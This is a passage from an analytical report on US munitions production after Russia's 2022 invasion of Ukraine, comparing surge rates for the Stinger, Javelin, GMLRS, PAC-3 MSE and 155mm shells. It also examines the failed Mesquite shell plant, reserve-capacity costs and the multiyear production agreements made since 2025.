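Percentage increases make growth look larger on lines that started small. Javelin output rose by 25 missiles a month and PAC-3 MSE output by 21. Comparing these raw numbers would also be misleading, because a PAC-3 MSE costs far more than a Javelin, but the Javelin line did add a few hundred missiles a year.

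### Stinger: a line that ran only for foreign buyers

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired missile used against low-flying aircraft. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States had not bought one for 18 years. U.S. stocks were full, and the Army was extending the life of its old missiles and planning to buy a successor. Raytheon, the manufacturer, had started and stopped the production line seven times to fill foreign orders. The foreign customers supplied many of the rare and outdated components for these small runs.

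The Army's decision not to buy more Stingers was defensible at the time. Stocks were full and a successor was on the way, so the missile would have failed the Defense Logistics Agency's tests for an MSR contract.

But the successor has taken longer than the Army hoped. In 2022 the Army planned to field it by fiscal year 2027, according to Inside Defense, although its 2023 budget request left out $60 million of research money for the project. In June 2026 the Army was still looking for companies that could deliver 11,000 of the new missiles from fiscal year 2028, according to *The US Army wants thousands of air defense missiles* (Peck, 2026). *Army Widens Stinger Surface-To-Air Missile Replacement Search* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin and Raytheon are developing competing designs and that the Army wants to test others next year.

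In 1993 Birkler and other RAND researchers screened 115 weapon systems to identify those whose production lines the United States might one day need to restart. They asked whether production was about to end, whether a future conflict might require more units than planned, and whether another system could take over. The Stinger version then in production was among the 35 systems that passed, because a war might use up Stingers quickly and no substitute was available or planned. The researchers said the list illustrated their method and was not a recommendation, so it would be unfair to treat it as a warning that the Army ignored. They also cautioned that waiting for a successor is risky, because budget pressure can end even promising programs.

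Birkler suggested that a military service could restart a missile line every few years to top up its stockpile and stay ready for a surge. The Stinger line did restart every few years, but the timing depended on foreign orders, and nobody had secured a lasting supply of parts.

The Army's May 2022 order for Stingers was worth $624 million and covered an estimated 1,300 missiles. Some components of the seeker, the part in the nose that finds the target, were no longer sold, so Raytheon had to redesign them. Stingers are assembled by hand, and most workers with the right skills had retired. Rocket motors were also scarce. According to Loidolt, the first estimate was that production could resume in 2023, but the Defense Department and Raytheon later expected no deliveries until at least mid-2026. Birkler had estimated that restarting production typically takes three to four years for complex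 systems such as armored vehicles and aircraft, and at least 18 months for simple ammunition.

Other records show that the Stinger line was still producing missiles, although Loidolt calls it "cold." In July 2021, seven months before the invasion, the Army awarded Raytheon a $320.7 million contract for Stinger production, according to MilitaryLeak (2021). The missiles were presumably for foreign customers, since the United States was not buying. After the invasion, an Army spokesperson said output would rise by 50 percent to 60 missiles a month by 2025 (Selinger, *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*). That implies a rate of about 40 a month at the time.

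The Stinger's motor plant had stayed open too. L3Harris (2024), whose subsidiary Aerojet Rocketdyne makes the motors, reported that an older plant had produced more than 60,000 sets of launch and flight motors. After production moved to Camden, Arkansas, in 2007, workers there made about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors for foreign sales and the Army's life-extension program. This was enough to preserve some skills, but was a small fraction of the older plant's output.

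The Stinger line was therefore partly warm. Workers were assembling missiles for customers who had supplied their own parts, but the normal supply of seeker components had ended. If Raytheon reached 60 missiles a month, its output grew by a larger percentage than GMLRS output did, although from a low base. The case is therefore better evidence of how long a new customer had to wait than of growth in total output.

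Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon expected work on the 2022 order to finish by the end of June 2026. The July 2021 contract had the same completion date, so the date may have come from that contract rather than from a forecast of when the first missiles would arrive.

There seems to be no public count of how many of the 1,300 missiles Raytheon has delivered. The Army is still buying Stingers and, after four years of urgent demand, still replacing obsolete parts. In September 2025 it awarded Raytheon another $578.6 million, extending production through 2031, according to Army Recognition's *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air-defense resilience*. A summary of the Army's 2026 budget request on the contracting site HigherGov lists redesigns of the missile's detector assembly, a roll sensor and custom chips. It also attributes a higher unit cost to the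 lack of foreign orders to combine with the Army's own.

### Javelin: a minimum rate and a shortage of motors

Of the four production lines, the Javelin's is the closest to one kept at its minimum sustaining rate, which it needed combined US and foreign orders to reach. Loidolt describes the line as only minimally active before the war. In 2022 it was making about 2,100 missiles a year. The United States has since given Ukraine more than 10,000 Javelins, nearly five years of output at the 2022 rate.

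The Javelin line never had to restart, so the Army could order more missiles and expect a steady flow. It bought over 2,000 in May 2022 and another 1,800 in September, and in 2023 it signed a three-year agreement worth up to $7 billion. But output grew slowly. In May 2022 the manufacturers, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, wanted to double output and thought this might take a couple of years. By February 2024 they had reached 2,400 a year. Their target, according to the Congressional Research Service, is 3,960 a year by the end of 2026. According to Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Up Javelin Supply Chain*, published in 2026, the company still hoped to reach its higher rate later that year.

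The main obstacle was the solid rocket motor, a casing packed with propellant that drives the missile. Most missile parts are similar to civilian products, which helps their makers survive a lull in defense orders. Solid rocket motors have almost no civilian buyers, so their makers lose most of their market when the Defense Department buys fewer missiles. Over several decades, the industry has shrunk to a few companies. Loidolt cites an estimate that about 1,000 lower-tier suppliers provide materials and components for the motors. The Javelin's motor maker had trouble with its own suppliers and could not deliver on the faster schedule.

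In peacetime, one motor company can serve many missile programs because each needs only a modest number. In this crisis the Army wanted more Stingers, Javelins, GMLRS rockets and Patriot interceptors at the same time, and all four lines had motor problems. A program manager can't prevent such problems by keeping one assembly line at its MSR, because those orders give the motor maker some steady business but don't pay for enough capacity to serve every program at once.

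Labor, tools and test equipment were also in short supply. In the Army's data, the Javelin's maximum production rate fell after 2022, even as actual output rose slightly. The maximum rate is an estimate, and program officials may have lowered it after learning how little the supply chain could support. If so, the earlier figure overstated the surge capacity of a line that nobody had tried to speed up.

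GAO's *Ukraine*, a 2024 review of how the Defense Department was replacing weapons, lists $78 million of emergency money for Javelin production and $211 million for motor suppliers that serve several weapons. It also describes an unnamed missile program whose supplier had production trouble and stopped deliveries for several months. The program found a second source and paid to raise that company's output. Adding a supplier can work, but the new company must build capacity and qualify its product, so it is of little use in the first year of a crisis.

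The Javelin still depends on foreign sales. Lockheed Martin's *US Army Awards the Javelin Joint Venture $900.5M Contract* (2025) describes a contract worth up to $900.5 million, whose buyers include Brazil and Tunisia. These orders help cover the line's fixed costs, but in a crisis foreign customers may compete with the Army for missiles. Obsolete parts also remain a problem. According to a HigherGov summary of the program's budget, engineers are working on a new guidance section and must qualify it before stocks of current components run out.

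### GMLRS: parts bought before the crisis

Loidolt gives GMLRS output in 2024 as 14,000 a month, which is almost certainly a slip for 14,000 a year. The Defense Department's figure is 1,167 a month, which the Congressional Research Service converts to 14,000 annually. At 14,000 a month, the manufacturer would have made more rockets in two months than the Army and its partners had bought in five years. The 40 percent increase is correct.

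From 2017 to 2021 the Army and foreign governments bought more than 26,000 GMLRS rockets, an average of over 5,000 a year. These purchases gave Lockheed Martin and the program's managers a reason to look for weak points in the supply chain and the money to fix some of them. They bought a lifetime supply of the guidance set's custom chips so that rocket production could continue if the chip maker stopped making them. By 2021 Lockheed Martin had also found a second supplier of rocket motors and begun to build up its capacity. The Stinger program had done neither when it needed to expand.

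This preparation was incomplete. The Army had admitted before the war that components in the fuze, proximity sensor, guidance set and motor were becoming obsolete. At the end of 2023 it still had to update the guidance set and resume production of the containers that hold the rockets in the launcher. Motors ran short despite the second supplier, and Lockheed Martin began what it called a "campaign-like" search for another. The Army eventually wants to double output, but shortages of labor, tools and test equipment make this difficult.

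Loidolt attributes the 40 percent GMLRS increase to work done before the invasion and not to emergency spending, but GAO's figures suggest that both may have mattered. The Defense Department bought GMLRS parts early with $121 million of emergency money because of obsolescence and long lead times. GAO reports that in another missile program, which it does not name, the wait for circuit cards and other electronic parts threatened to grow from 19 months to 34, but ordering in advance kept it at 19. Orders placed before the invasion probably made the GMLRS increase possible, but emergency money may have prevented new delays from cancelling it.

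### PAC-3 MSE: an expansion already under way

The PAC-3 MSE had the largest increase and the longest preparation. The Army bought more than 1,000 of these interceptors between 2015 and 2021. The missile's program office kept a schedule for redesigning parts and considered the risk of obsolescence when choosing them. Lockheed Martin began expanding its factory in Camden, Arkansas, in 2019 and opened the new building in October 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the company already planned to produce 500 missiles a year.

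Output doubled from 21 to 42 a month, or from about 250 to 500 a year, according to the Defense Department. Lockheed Martin's figures, also in the Congressional Research Service report, show a two-thirds increase, from 300 a year before 2022 to 500 by early 2024. The two counts probably use different starting dates. The company later reached 550 a year ahead of schedule, and its target for 2027 was 650.

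Most of this growth followed a plan that predated the crisis, so it was not a surge. Without the war, Lockheed Martin would presumably have reached about 500 missiles a year. The war may have brought the later increases forward, which still required the seeker supplier to expand quickly and motor makers to solve production problems. The case is limited evidence of how fast a factory can respond to unexpected demand. It does show how long the response would have taken without earlier preparation, because the building alone needed about three years.

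### Did the earlier orders cause the later growth?

The Army and its allies bought GMLRS and PAC-3 MSE in large numbers because they expected to need them. The same judgment could have led them to give these missiles more money and attention after 2022. In that case, the missiles' high priority would explain both the early orders and the later growth, and the orders themselves might have contributed little to that growth.

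Readers can check part of this against GAO's review, which lists the emergency money that went into production capacity between February 2022 and January 2024 and the missiles the Defense Department had chosen for multiyear procurement (contracts that commit the government to purchases over several years).

| Missile | Emergency money for production capacity | Multiyear contract, as of April 2024 | Change in output, 2022–2024 |
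|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | $101 million | Not pursued | No official figure |
| Javelin | $78 million | Not pursued | +14% |
| GMLRS | $121 million | Planned | +40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | None listed | Planned | +100% |

The amount of funding each missile received does not match its increase in production. The Stinger received almost as much as GMLRS for a much smaller production line, and PAC-3 MSE, which had the largest increase, is not on GAO's list. The Defense Department has separately reported $755 million of Ukraine-related spending on PAC-3 MSE, but that total includes missile purchases as well as tooling. Urgency after the invasion does not explain the results either, since the Army ordered Stingers and Javelins within weeks of it.

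The multiyear contracts fit the priority explanation better. A company that expects five years of orders has more reason to add machines than one that expects a single large purchase. Congress had allowed multiyear contracts for all four missiles. Officials' reasons for not using them on some programs included uncertain demand and the limited future of older weapons. The contracts came too late to have produced much of the growth by 2024, as the Army signed the one for PAC-3 MSE in June of that year. But Lockheed Martin may have acted on the expectation of long-term orders, which was stronger for PAC-3 MSE and GMLRS than for the other two.

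Priority cannot replace a factory or a stock of chips. Lockheed Martin began its PAC-3 expansion in 2019 and had its second GMLRS motor supplier by 2021, so both advantages predate the response to the war. In May 2022 the Stinger had priority, a signed contract and plenty of money, but Raytheon still had no seeker components for it. Priority may well be why some missiles received early orders, but it seems to have raised output largely through those orders and the investments that came with them.

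The age of the missiles is harder to rule out. The PAC-3 MSE is the newest and its production grew most, followed by GMLRS and then the Javelin, and the Stinger is the oldest. Armies tend to buy new missiles in large numbers and old ones rarely, and old missiles also have more obsolete parts, whether or not anyone is buying them. Four cases are too few to separate these effects. The GMLRS record suggests that regular orders make age easier to manage. Some of its parts were also going out of production, but the program's managers knew which ones and had bought some of them in time.

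The study also covers only about the first two years after the invasion. GAO expected some of the emergency investments to take several years to reach full effect, and Loidolt accepts that they may still work. If Javelin output reaches 3,960 a year, it will be 89 percent above the 2022 level, close to the increase PAC-3 MSE had achieved by 2024. The earlier investment would then have provided a lead of about two years rather than a permanently larger supply, though in a war that lead could be most of what the government was paying for.

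The evidence suggests that early orders helped when they came with spare factory space, stocks of vulnerable parts and a second source for the worst bottleneck. There is much weaker support for the claim that orders alone are enough. Other weapons would be a stronger test, especially any that the government had bought steadily but still could not produce much faster. Artillery shells partly fit this description, since their line was active in 2022 but its output still fell far short of what Ukraine needed.

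### What a minimum rate would have bought

None of the four cases shows that a government can pay to keep a line at its MSR and expect a large surge. GMLRS and PAC-3 MSE were selling well before the crisis, and someone had already paid to expand their capacity. The Javelin was the line that depended on reaching its MSR, and its output rose only 14 percent in two years. It still had an advantage over the Stinger, because the Army could add to an existing production run without waiting for a redesigned seeker. Faster growth would also have required spare capacity at the motor maker, which a break-even calculation for the missile does not include.

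*The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026) recommends that the Defense Department treat production of selected munitions as a readiness requirement and fund it continuously. It also calls for surge data from lower-tier suppliers and for exercises in which a company actually makes a munition or component at a faster pace. Such an exercise might have revealed the Javelin's motor problem before the war. Since 2025, the Pentagon has sought longer production agreements, with penalties for companies that miss agreed rates, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

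The 2022 Stinger order, at about $480,000 a missile, gives a rough idea of what continuous funding costs. If the Army had bought 100 a year at that price through the 18 years without orders, it would have spent about $860 million and received 1,800 missiles, 500 more than it ordered in 2022. Its stocks were already full, so for most of that time these missiles would have been worth much less to it than they cost. The figure of 100 a year is an assumption and could be well below the MSR, particularly in years without foreign orders.

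A cheaper policy would have concentrated on the parts. Foreign customers were already paying for occasional assembly work, and the clearest shortage for the Army's order was in seeker components. The Army could have bought a reserve of those components before they went off the market, or paid for a redesign while it still had full stocks. Neither would have brought back the retired workers or increased the supply of motors, but the Army could have completed the years-long redesign before the war. An especially important rule change, in Loidolt's view, would be for Congress to permit buying and storing long-lead materials without ordering the finished missiles at the same time.

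## The 155mm artillery shell: an active line that could not grow fast enough

The production line for the US Army's standard 155mm artillery shell was already running when Russia invaded Ukraine, with experienced staff and a regular customer. Output rose from about 14,000 shells a month in early 2022 to 40,000 in 2024, a larger percentage increase than the Defense Department reported for any of the missiles sent to Ukraine. But Ukrainian forces were firing about 8,000 rounds a day, according to *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026). At that rate, a year of prewar US output would last three weeks. The Army set a goal of 100,000 shells a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was still making less than half that.

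### From a steel block to a finished shot

The shell starts as a block of steel. Workers heat it, use presses to forge it into a hollow body, and machine it to size. They weld on a rotating band, a ring of softer metal that grips the grooves in the gun barrel and makes the shell spin. An Army notice reposted by SamSearch lists the remaining steps as heat treatment, ultrasonic testing, a phosphate coating and paint. The Army calls the result "projectile metal parts."

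A second factory, known as a load, assemble and pack plant, fills the body with an explosive, usually TNT, and packs the shells on pallets. Other factories make the fuze, which sets off the explosive, and the propelling charge, which drives the shell out of the gun. The gun crew brings these pieces together. The Army's goal, as Dawoud (2025), in *Army seeks to expand and accelerate 155 mm production*, put it, was 100,000 "shots" a month, and a shot needs all of the pieces. The supply of new shots therefore depends on the slowest factory:

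**complete shots = the smallest of metal bodies, filled shells, fuzes and propelling charges**

### How the Army paid for the plants before 2022

The Army buys most of its ammunition from five plants that the government owns and contractors run. The plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, forges shell bodies, and the Iowa Army Ammunition Plant fills and packs them. The government keeps all five because companies will not maintain so much capacity themselves. GAO's *Army Ammunition* (2022) reports that at four of the five plants, including Scranton and Iowa, the operator ran and maintained the site at no direct cost to the government. In return, the operator could use the plant to produce ammunition orders and recovered its upkeep costs through the price of the ammunition.

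Much of the holding cost was therefore included in the price of each round, and the money for upkeep rose and fell with the Army's orders. At the plant in Radford, Virginia, the Army tried something closer to the "fixed costs only" option in the Defense Logistics Agency's list, paying for upkeep directly from 2017. Army auditors found that this cost an extra $15.7 million in 2019, because the plant's other customers no longer shared the expense. In 2022 the Army went back to covering upkeep mainly through prices.

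Neither method gave operators much reason to add machines. Operators at four of the five plants told GAO that they could not earn back an investment before their contracts ended. The Army had tried to encourage investment with contracts of up to 25 years, without success. So the government paid for most modernization from the same annual budget that bought the ammunition ($2.9 billion in fiscal year 2021), and money spent on a new forging press could not be spent on shells.

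The Army Science Board, which advises the Army's leaders, reported in 2023 that officials had cut munitions budgets to pay other bills. Under contracts like these, a cut in shell orders also reduces the money the operator recovers for upkeep. The board also found that no single authority set minimum sustaining rates. Shells pass through several factories, so a sensible rate for shell bodies is of little use if the explosives plant is planning for a different one.

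GAO found similar confusion about who managed the plants. The agreement dividing the work between two of the main Army organizations dated from 2004 and no longer matched what they did. Officials at one plant blamed poor coordination for the purchase of a $2.8 million machine that could not do its job. In July 2025, nearly three years after GAO recommended new documents, the Army said it would finish them in early fiscal year 2026. Beyond shells, a GAO study found no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements, as Peck (2026) reported in November in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*.

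Douglas Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, called keeping the plants "a well-placed bet" in CSIS's *Pressing Challenges to U.S. Army Acquisition*. He said the plants had room to expand because they had not been fully busy before the war, and the Army moved them to three shifts.

### What the extra shifts achieved

Production rose fairly quickly at first, doubling in a year to 28,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*. It then reached 30,000, which the Army's *US Army and industry partners mobilize to boost US artillery production* credits to added shifts, supply chain spending and other targeted investments. A warm line should make this kind of quick increase possible. The workers knew the process, the shell was already qualified, and nobody had to redesign a discontinued part, as Raytheon did for the Stinger.

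Growth then stopped. In July 2025, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that output was still 40,000 shells a month, the rate the Army had announced almost a year earlier. In its forecasts, the Army had assumed that new plants would provide further growth once the old ones reached capacity. It had expected to make 70,000 to 80,000 shells a month by the end of 2024, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. By mid-2025, it had moved the date for reaching 100,000 a month to spring 2026.

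The published figures do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Shells a month | What the figure seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 to 14,500 | Output |
| 2023 | 28,000 | Output |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 40,000 | Output |
| February 2026 | 56,000 | Probably capacity |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | Output, perhaps without Canadian parts |
| September 2026 | 71,000 | Forecast capacity for metal parts |

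The fall from 56,000 to 36,000 within a month is the strangest feature of this record. The higher figure comes from Brent Ingraham, Bush's successor, who told Congress how many shells the Army was "able to manufacture," in the words of Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026). The lower one comes from the Defense Department's Inspector General, whose office published its *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) in July. (DoW stands for Department of War, the name the Defense Department now uses.)

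The Inspector General's plant-by-plant figures, which appear in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), suggest an explanation.

| Metal parts plant | Planned monthly output | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
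| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The planned output of the two Pennsylvania plants adds up to exactly 56,000, and their actual output to exactly 36,000. Ingraham may have been describing the plants' planned output, while the Inspector General reported what they actually made. Both matches could be coincidences, and neither official has explained the figures in public. But if the 36,000 leaves out the Canadian parts and the earlier 40,000 included them, output rose slightly after 2025, to 46,000, rather than falling.

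No output figure for autumn 2026 seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the three working plants reached the 71,000 shells that the Army had forecast for September. To do so, Scranton would have had to more than double its output in six months, after problems upgrading its equipment had held it back. Even 71,000 would have left the Army far from its goal. A former Army official told ProPublica in June that the United States was still not close to 100,000.

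### Metal parts and the Mesquite plant

Between February 2022 and September 2025, the Army spent $4.5 billion producing 155mm shells (Vandiver, 2026). The Inspector General concluded that metal parts were "the limiting factor" (Army Times, 2026). Assembly was expanding much faster. The Army awarded a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex at the Iowa plant (Chambers, 2025). It also opened an assembly plant in Parsons, Kansas, for 12,000 shells a month and another in Camden, Arkansas, for 50,000 a month when fully running.

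The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. If the metal parts plants make 71,000 bodies a month, about half of that capacity will go unused. Assembly capacity alone is therefore not a sign that the Army will pass its 100,000 goal by then, although Altman (2026) treats it as one in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*.

A plant in Mesquite, near Dallas, was supposed to make most of the missing shell bodies. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which also runs the Scranton and Wilkes-Barre plants, received the first contract in November 2022. It proposed using machines from Repkon, a Turkish company, rather than copying the method used at Scranton. Repkon's machines finish shaping the body by flow-forming, in which a fast-spinning machine squeezes and rolls the metal outward. Repkon had a complete production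 line available, and Army officials expected adapting it to take less time than ordering new equipment.

But Repkon had designed the line for the M107, a shell that dates from 1958. The Army wanted the newer M795, which is longer and uses a different steel. According to ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company and the government, the machines had never made the newer shell. Repkon said that other countries were using its equipment for the older one, but would not let the Americans inspect those lines, citing customer privacy. The company had proposed one production line, but the Army ordered three.

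Officials did not first require a demonstration that the equipment could complete the whole process and meet the Army's specifications. The Army told ProPublica that formal testing was impossible until all the machinery was in place. That may be true of a full qualification test, but it is also a reason to install one line before buying the other two.

General Dynamics began missing milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, and former workers described presses that misshaped nearly every shell, robot arms that caught fire and long shifts with nothing to do. In August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. As of March 2026 the plant had not made one acceptable part. The Inspector General put the Army's spending at $469 million, and the Army later told ProPublica it was $533 million.

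The company told the Inspector General that it had "met or exceeded requirements." Its spokesperson said ProPublica's reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances," but did not respond when asked to identify the errors. Firat Gezen, who ran the business when it proposed the machines, maintained that they were the fastest option available.

The Army did not end the contract. A former official told ProPublica that terminating it for default would have meant years of litigation. Under an agreement reached in 2026, General Dynamics will finish the plant with its own money, reportedly $200 million. It will replace most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like Scranton's and expects to start production in 2027. The plant will have two lines instead of three and make 20,000 shell bodies a month, mainly for foreign customers. The Army says it will recover money through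 discounts on future orders but has not said how much.

The Army plans to get another 9,000 shell bodies a month from new sources by December 2028. With 20,000 from Mesquite and 71,000 from the three other plants, the monthly total would be 100,000. The Army would then meet its goal about three years late, if every plant performs as planned and bodies made for foreign buyers count toward the total. The Inspector General was not persuaded and noted that the Army had not explained how Mesquite would reach its new rate.

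Some of this failure comes from how the Army ran the contract. Scranton officials had complained about the company's responsiveness and equipment maintenance, and were concerned that nobody else had been allowed to compete for Mesquite. Army Contracting Command answered that no one had raised such concerns with it, that it had approval to award the work without competition, and that it had notified Congress. Competition might have produced a better proposal, but it would have taken time, and any competitor would have had less experience because by 2022 General Dynamics was the only US producer of these shell bodies.

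That experience was the main thing the Army had preserved through years of low-rate production. It helped at Wilkes-Barre, where the same company met its target in full, but much less at Mesquite, where the machines and the process were new. Low-rate production keeps workers skilled at the process they already use, but it does not provide a second building or set of presses. If the government has to buy those in a hurry, it may choose equipment that the experienced workers have never used.

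### Explosives and propellant

Even with enough metal bodies, production would run into other limits, such as the supply of TNT. An M795 holds nearly 11 kilograms of TNT, so the prewar output of 14,000 shells a month needed about 1,800 tonnes a year, and an output of 100,000 a month needs about 13,000. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and has since relied on imports and recovered stocks. Those sources could keep a domestic shell line open at a low rate. In a war, however, other countries also want more TNT, and a foreign supplier may have to serve its own army first.

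The Army has awarded a $435 million contract for a new TNT plant, again without competition. The contractor began as Repkon's American offshoot and changed its name to Paligen Technologies in March 2026. Paligen told ProPublica that it and Repkon are "wholly separate companies." Making TNT differs from shaping steel, so the trouble at Mesquite is weak evidence about whether this plant will work, but it does give the Army a good reason to test early and keep its other suppliers.

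The propelling charge is a separate product with its own factories. US howitzers use modular charges, and the crew loads more modules to fire farther, up to five for the longest range. In April 2026 DCMA, the agency that oversees defense contracts, announced the opening of an upgraded plant that will more than double one company's output to 80,000 "containers" a month. That would be enough for 80,000 shots at the longest range if each container holds five modules, but only 16,000 if it holds one. Even if the higher figure is right, the company could previously supply fewer than 40,000 such shots a month, which suggests that charges would have become a constraint soon after metal bodies did.

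The Army's first doubling of shell production did not need a new source of TNT, and foreign suppliers could apparently cover the increase. But a sevenfold rise requires about seven times as much of every input, and a shortage of any one can limit production, as a shortage of rocket motors did for missiles.

### What a larger reserve would have cost

The Army needed capacity for another 86,000 shells a month. No official estimate seems to exist of what this capacity would have cost before 2022, but the prices of the new plants give a rough idea of whether the cost would have been reasonable.

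Mesquite was to cost $469 million and make 30,000 metal bodies a month. At that rate, capacity for 86,000 a month would cost about $1.3 billion. The Parsons assembly plant cost the Army $36 million for a capacity of 12,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*, which implies about $0.3 billion for 86,000. Adding $0.4 billion for the TNT plant brings the total to about $2 billion, excluding propellant and fuzes.

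This figure is probably too low. The money spent on Mesquite paid for a plant that did not work, and the Iowa complex alone costs far more than the whole allowance for assembly. The $4.5 billion the Army spent through September 2025 could be an upper figure, although it may cover shells as well as plants.

Suppose, ignoring interest, that the plants last 20 years and yearly upkeep costs 5 percent of their price. A $2 billion reserve costs $200 million a year, or about 7 percent of the 2021 ammunition budget, and a $4.5 billion reserve costs $450 million, or about 16 percent. These are large sums for a budget that officials were already cutting to pay other bills. If the yearly chance of a war like this one is 5 percent, the cheaper reserve has to prevent $4 billion in losses per war to pass the insurance test, and the more expensive one $9 billion.

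In return, the Army might have been making 100,000 shells a month by one year after the invasion, once it had hired workers and built up supplies. Actual output over the following three years averaged very roughly 35,000 a month, a difference of about 2.3 million shells in total. The United States sent more than 3 million to Ukraine. The Army would still have had to pay for the extra shells and find the steel and propellant for them.

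Buying more shells in peacetime is a serious alternative, because artillery shells keep for decades. At an assumed $3,000 for a complete round, $200 million a year would have bought about 67,000 rounds annually, or 1.3 million over 20 years. All of them would have been available on the first day of the war. The reserve plants would have needed about 20 months at full output to make that many additional shells, and would not have finished until more than two and a half years after the invasion. The extra orders would also have raised the line's normal output from 14,000 a month to nearly 20,000, giving the operators more money for upkeep.

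A stockpile is therefore better for a short war but runs out in a long one. The Army might have done best with a larger stockpile and a smaller reserve of the things that took longest to obtain, such as forging presses for the proven process and a domestic source of TNT. The stockpile would have supplied shells while the Army brought that reserve into use.

Reserve machines also have to match the current product. If the Army had bought spare forging lines when the M107 was its standard shell and then left them idle, it could have faced much the same problem in 2022 as at Mesquite. To avoid this, it would have had to make a trial batch of the M795 on the spare lines, and another whenever the design changed. These trials would have added to the holding cost, but they would have revealed any mismatch in peacetime, when the Army still had time to order different machines.

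## Long-term munitions orders since 2025: US production agreements and Europe's standing capacity

Since late 2025 the US Defense Department has tried to expand production capacity by promising companies several years of purchases, far above the current rate, and expecting them to build the extra plant themselves. These purchases are meant to make a much larger line worth building, rather than just keep a line alive as a minimum sustaining rate does. The idea has some support, since large early orders seem to have helped GMLRS and PAC-3 MSE production before 2022. But the government has to keep ordering, and Congress funds most of the orders one year at a time.

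CSIS's *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy* found that contractors had usually waited for signed contracts before expanding. In Lockheed Martin's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), chief executive Jim Taiclet explained that yearly orders for a missile could swing by 50 percent and that the government could cancel a program outright. Missile makers are more exposed to such losses than companies with many customers because they have essentially a single buyer.

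### The council and its 14 munitions

The Pentagon set up the Munitions Acceleration Council in 2025 to remove obstacles to faster weapons production. The budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, lists 14 munitions that the council considers critical, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Munitions Acceleration Council identifies 14 ‘critical’ weapons for 2027*. Five are interceptors: PAC-3 MSE, THAAD (which stops ballistic missiles at high altitude), SM-6 and two versions of SM-3. Five more are long-range strike missiles, including two versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile. The other four are two air-to-air missiles, a low-cost cruise missile and a low-cost hypersonic weapon. Of the four missiles that Loidolt compared, only PAC-3 MSE is on the list.

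The Pentagon requested $70.5 billion for missiles, 188 percent more than in the previous year's budget. It sought about $40 billion of that through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority, but relying on this procedure later caused a problem.

Most deals begin with a framework agreement, which sets production targets and terms but commits no money. Congress then has to appropriate funds, and the Pentagon has to sign a contract. In its 2026 defense spending law, Congress allowed multiyear contracts for eight munitions. The largest contracts so far appear below. The figures are mainly from CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (August 2026), and the SM-6 award is from Stone's *US Navy awards RTX’s Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns* (2026).

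| Munition | Yearly rate before the agreement | Target yearly rate | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | About 600 | 2,000 | Up to $58.6 billion, July 2026 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | Up to $35 billion, June 2026 |
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | $22.9 billion, August 2026 |
| SM-6 | – | Over 500 | $24.4 billion, October 2026 |

The targets are for capacity, which can go unused. They also include missiles for foreign buyers, so the Pentagon does not intend to buy everything the plants could make.

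### How the PAC-3 MSE agreement works

Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in 2025. Under a seven-year agreement announced in January 2026, it is to reach 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. The first contract, in April, was worth $4.7 billion. In July the government added as much as $53.86 billion, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). Both awards let work begin before the two sides settle the final price.

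The company pays for the production facilities and plans to invest $8 billion to $9 billion through 2030 in more than 20 US sites for PAC-3 MSE and other munitions. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, contrasted this with the old practice, in which the government funded new factories and tools and "bore all the risk."

But the government still bears a good deal of it. Taiclet said that advance payments and other financing should leave the company's cash flow neutral in each year of the expansion. An index covers inflation. If Congress or a later administration cuts the orders, the government will reimburse the investment the company has not yet recovered through sales. If profit margins rise above a certain point, the two sides share the gain.

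Lockheed Martin's main risk is therefore failing to produce. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said that a company has to sell a certain number of munitions to earn back its investment, so one that misses its production goals loses that money. The contracts will also penalize companies for increasing production more slowly than agreed, though the size of the penalties does not seem to be public.

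This division of risk is sensible because each side pays for the failures it is best able to prevent. At Mesquite, General Dynamics would have had more reason to test one line before installing three if half a billion dollars of its own money had been at stake. But a penalty works only if the Pentagon is willing to collect it, and the prospect of litigation kept the Army from ending the Mesquite contract.

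The agreement again shows that a production line may need years of expansion to reach its reported maximum rate. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* reported in May 2026 that the PAC-3 MSE line could already make 2,000 a year with its existing tools and buildings if it worked at its surge rate. Taiclet agreed that the company had enough floor space for final assembly. But he said that reaching 2,000 would also require new tooling lines, more workers, more automation and second or third sources for some parts, and would take until the end of 2030.

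### If Congress does not pay

The Pentagon asked for 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in fiscal year 2027, up from 341 the year before. It put 2,936 of them, or 92 percent, in the reconciliation request, which left 267 in the regular budget, fewer than in the previous year's request.

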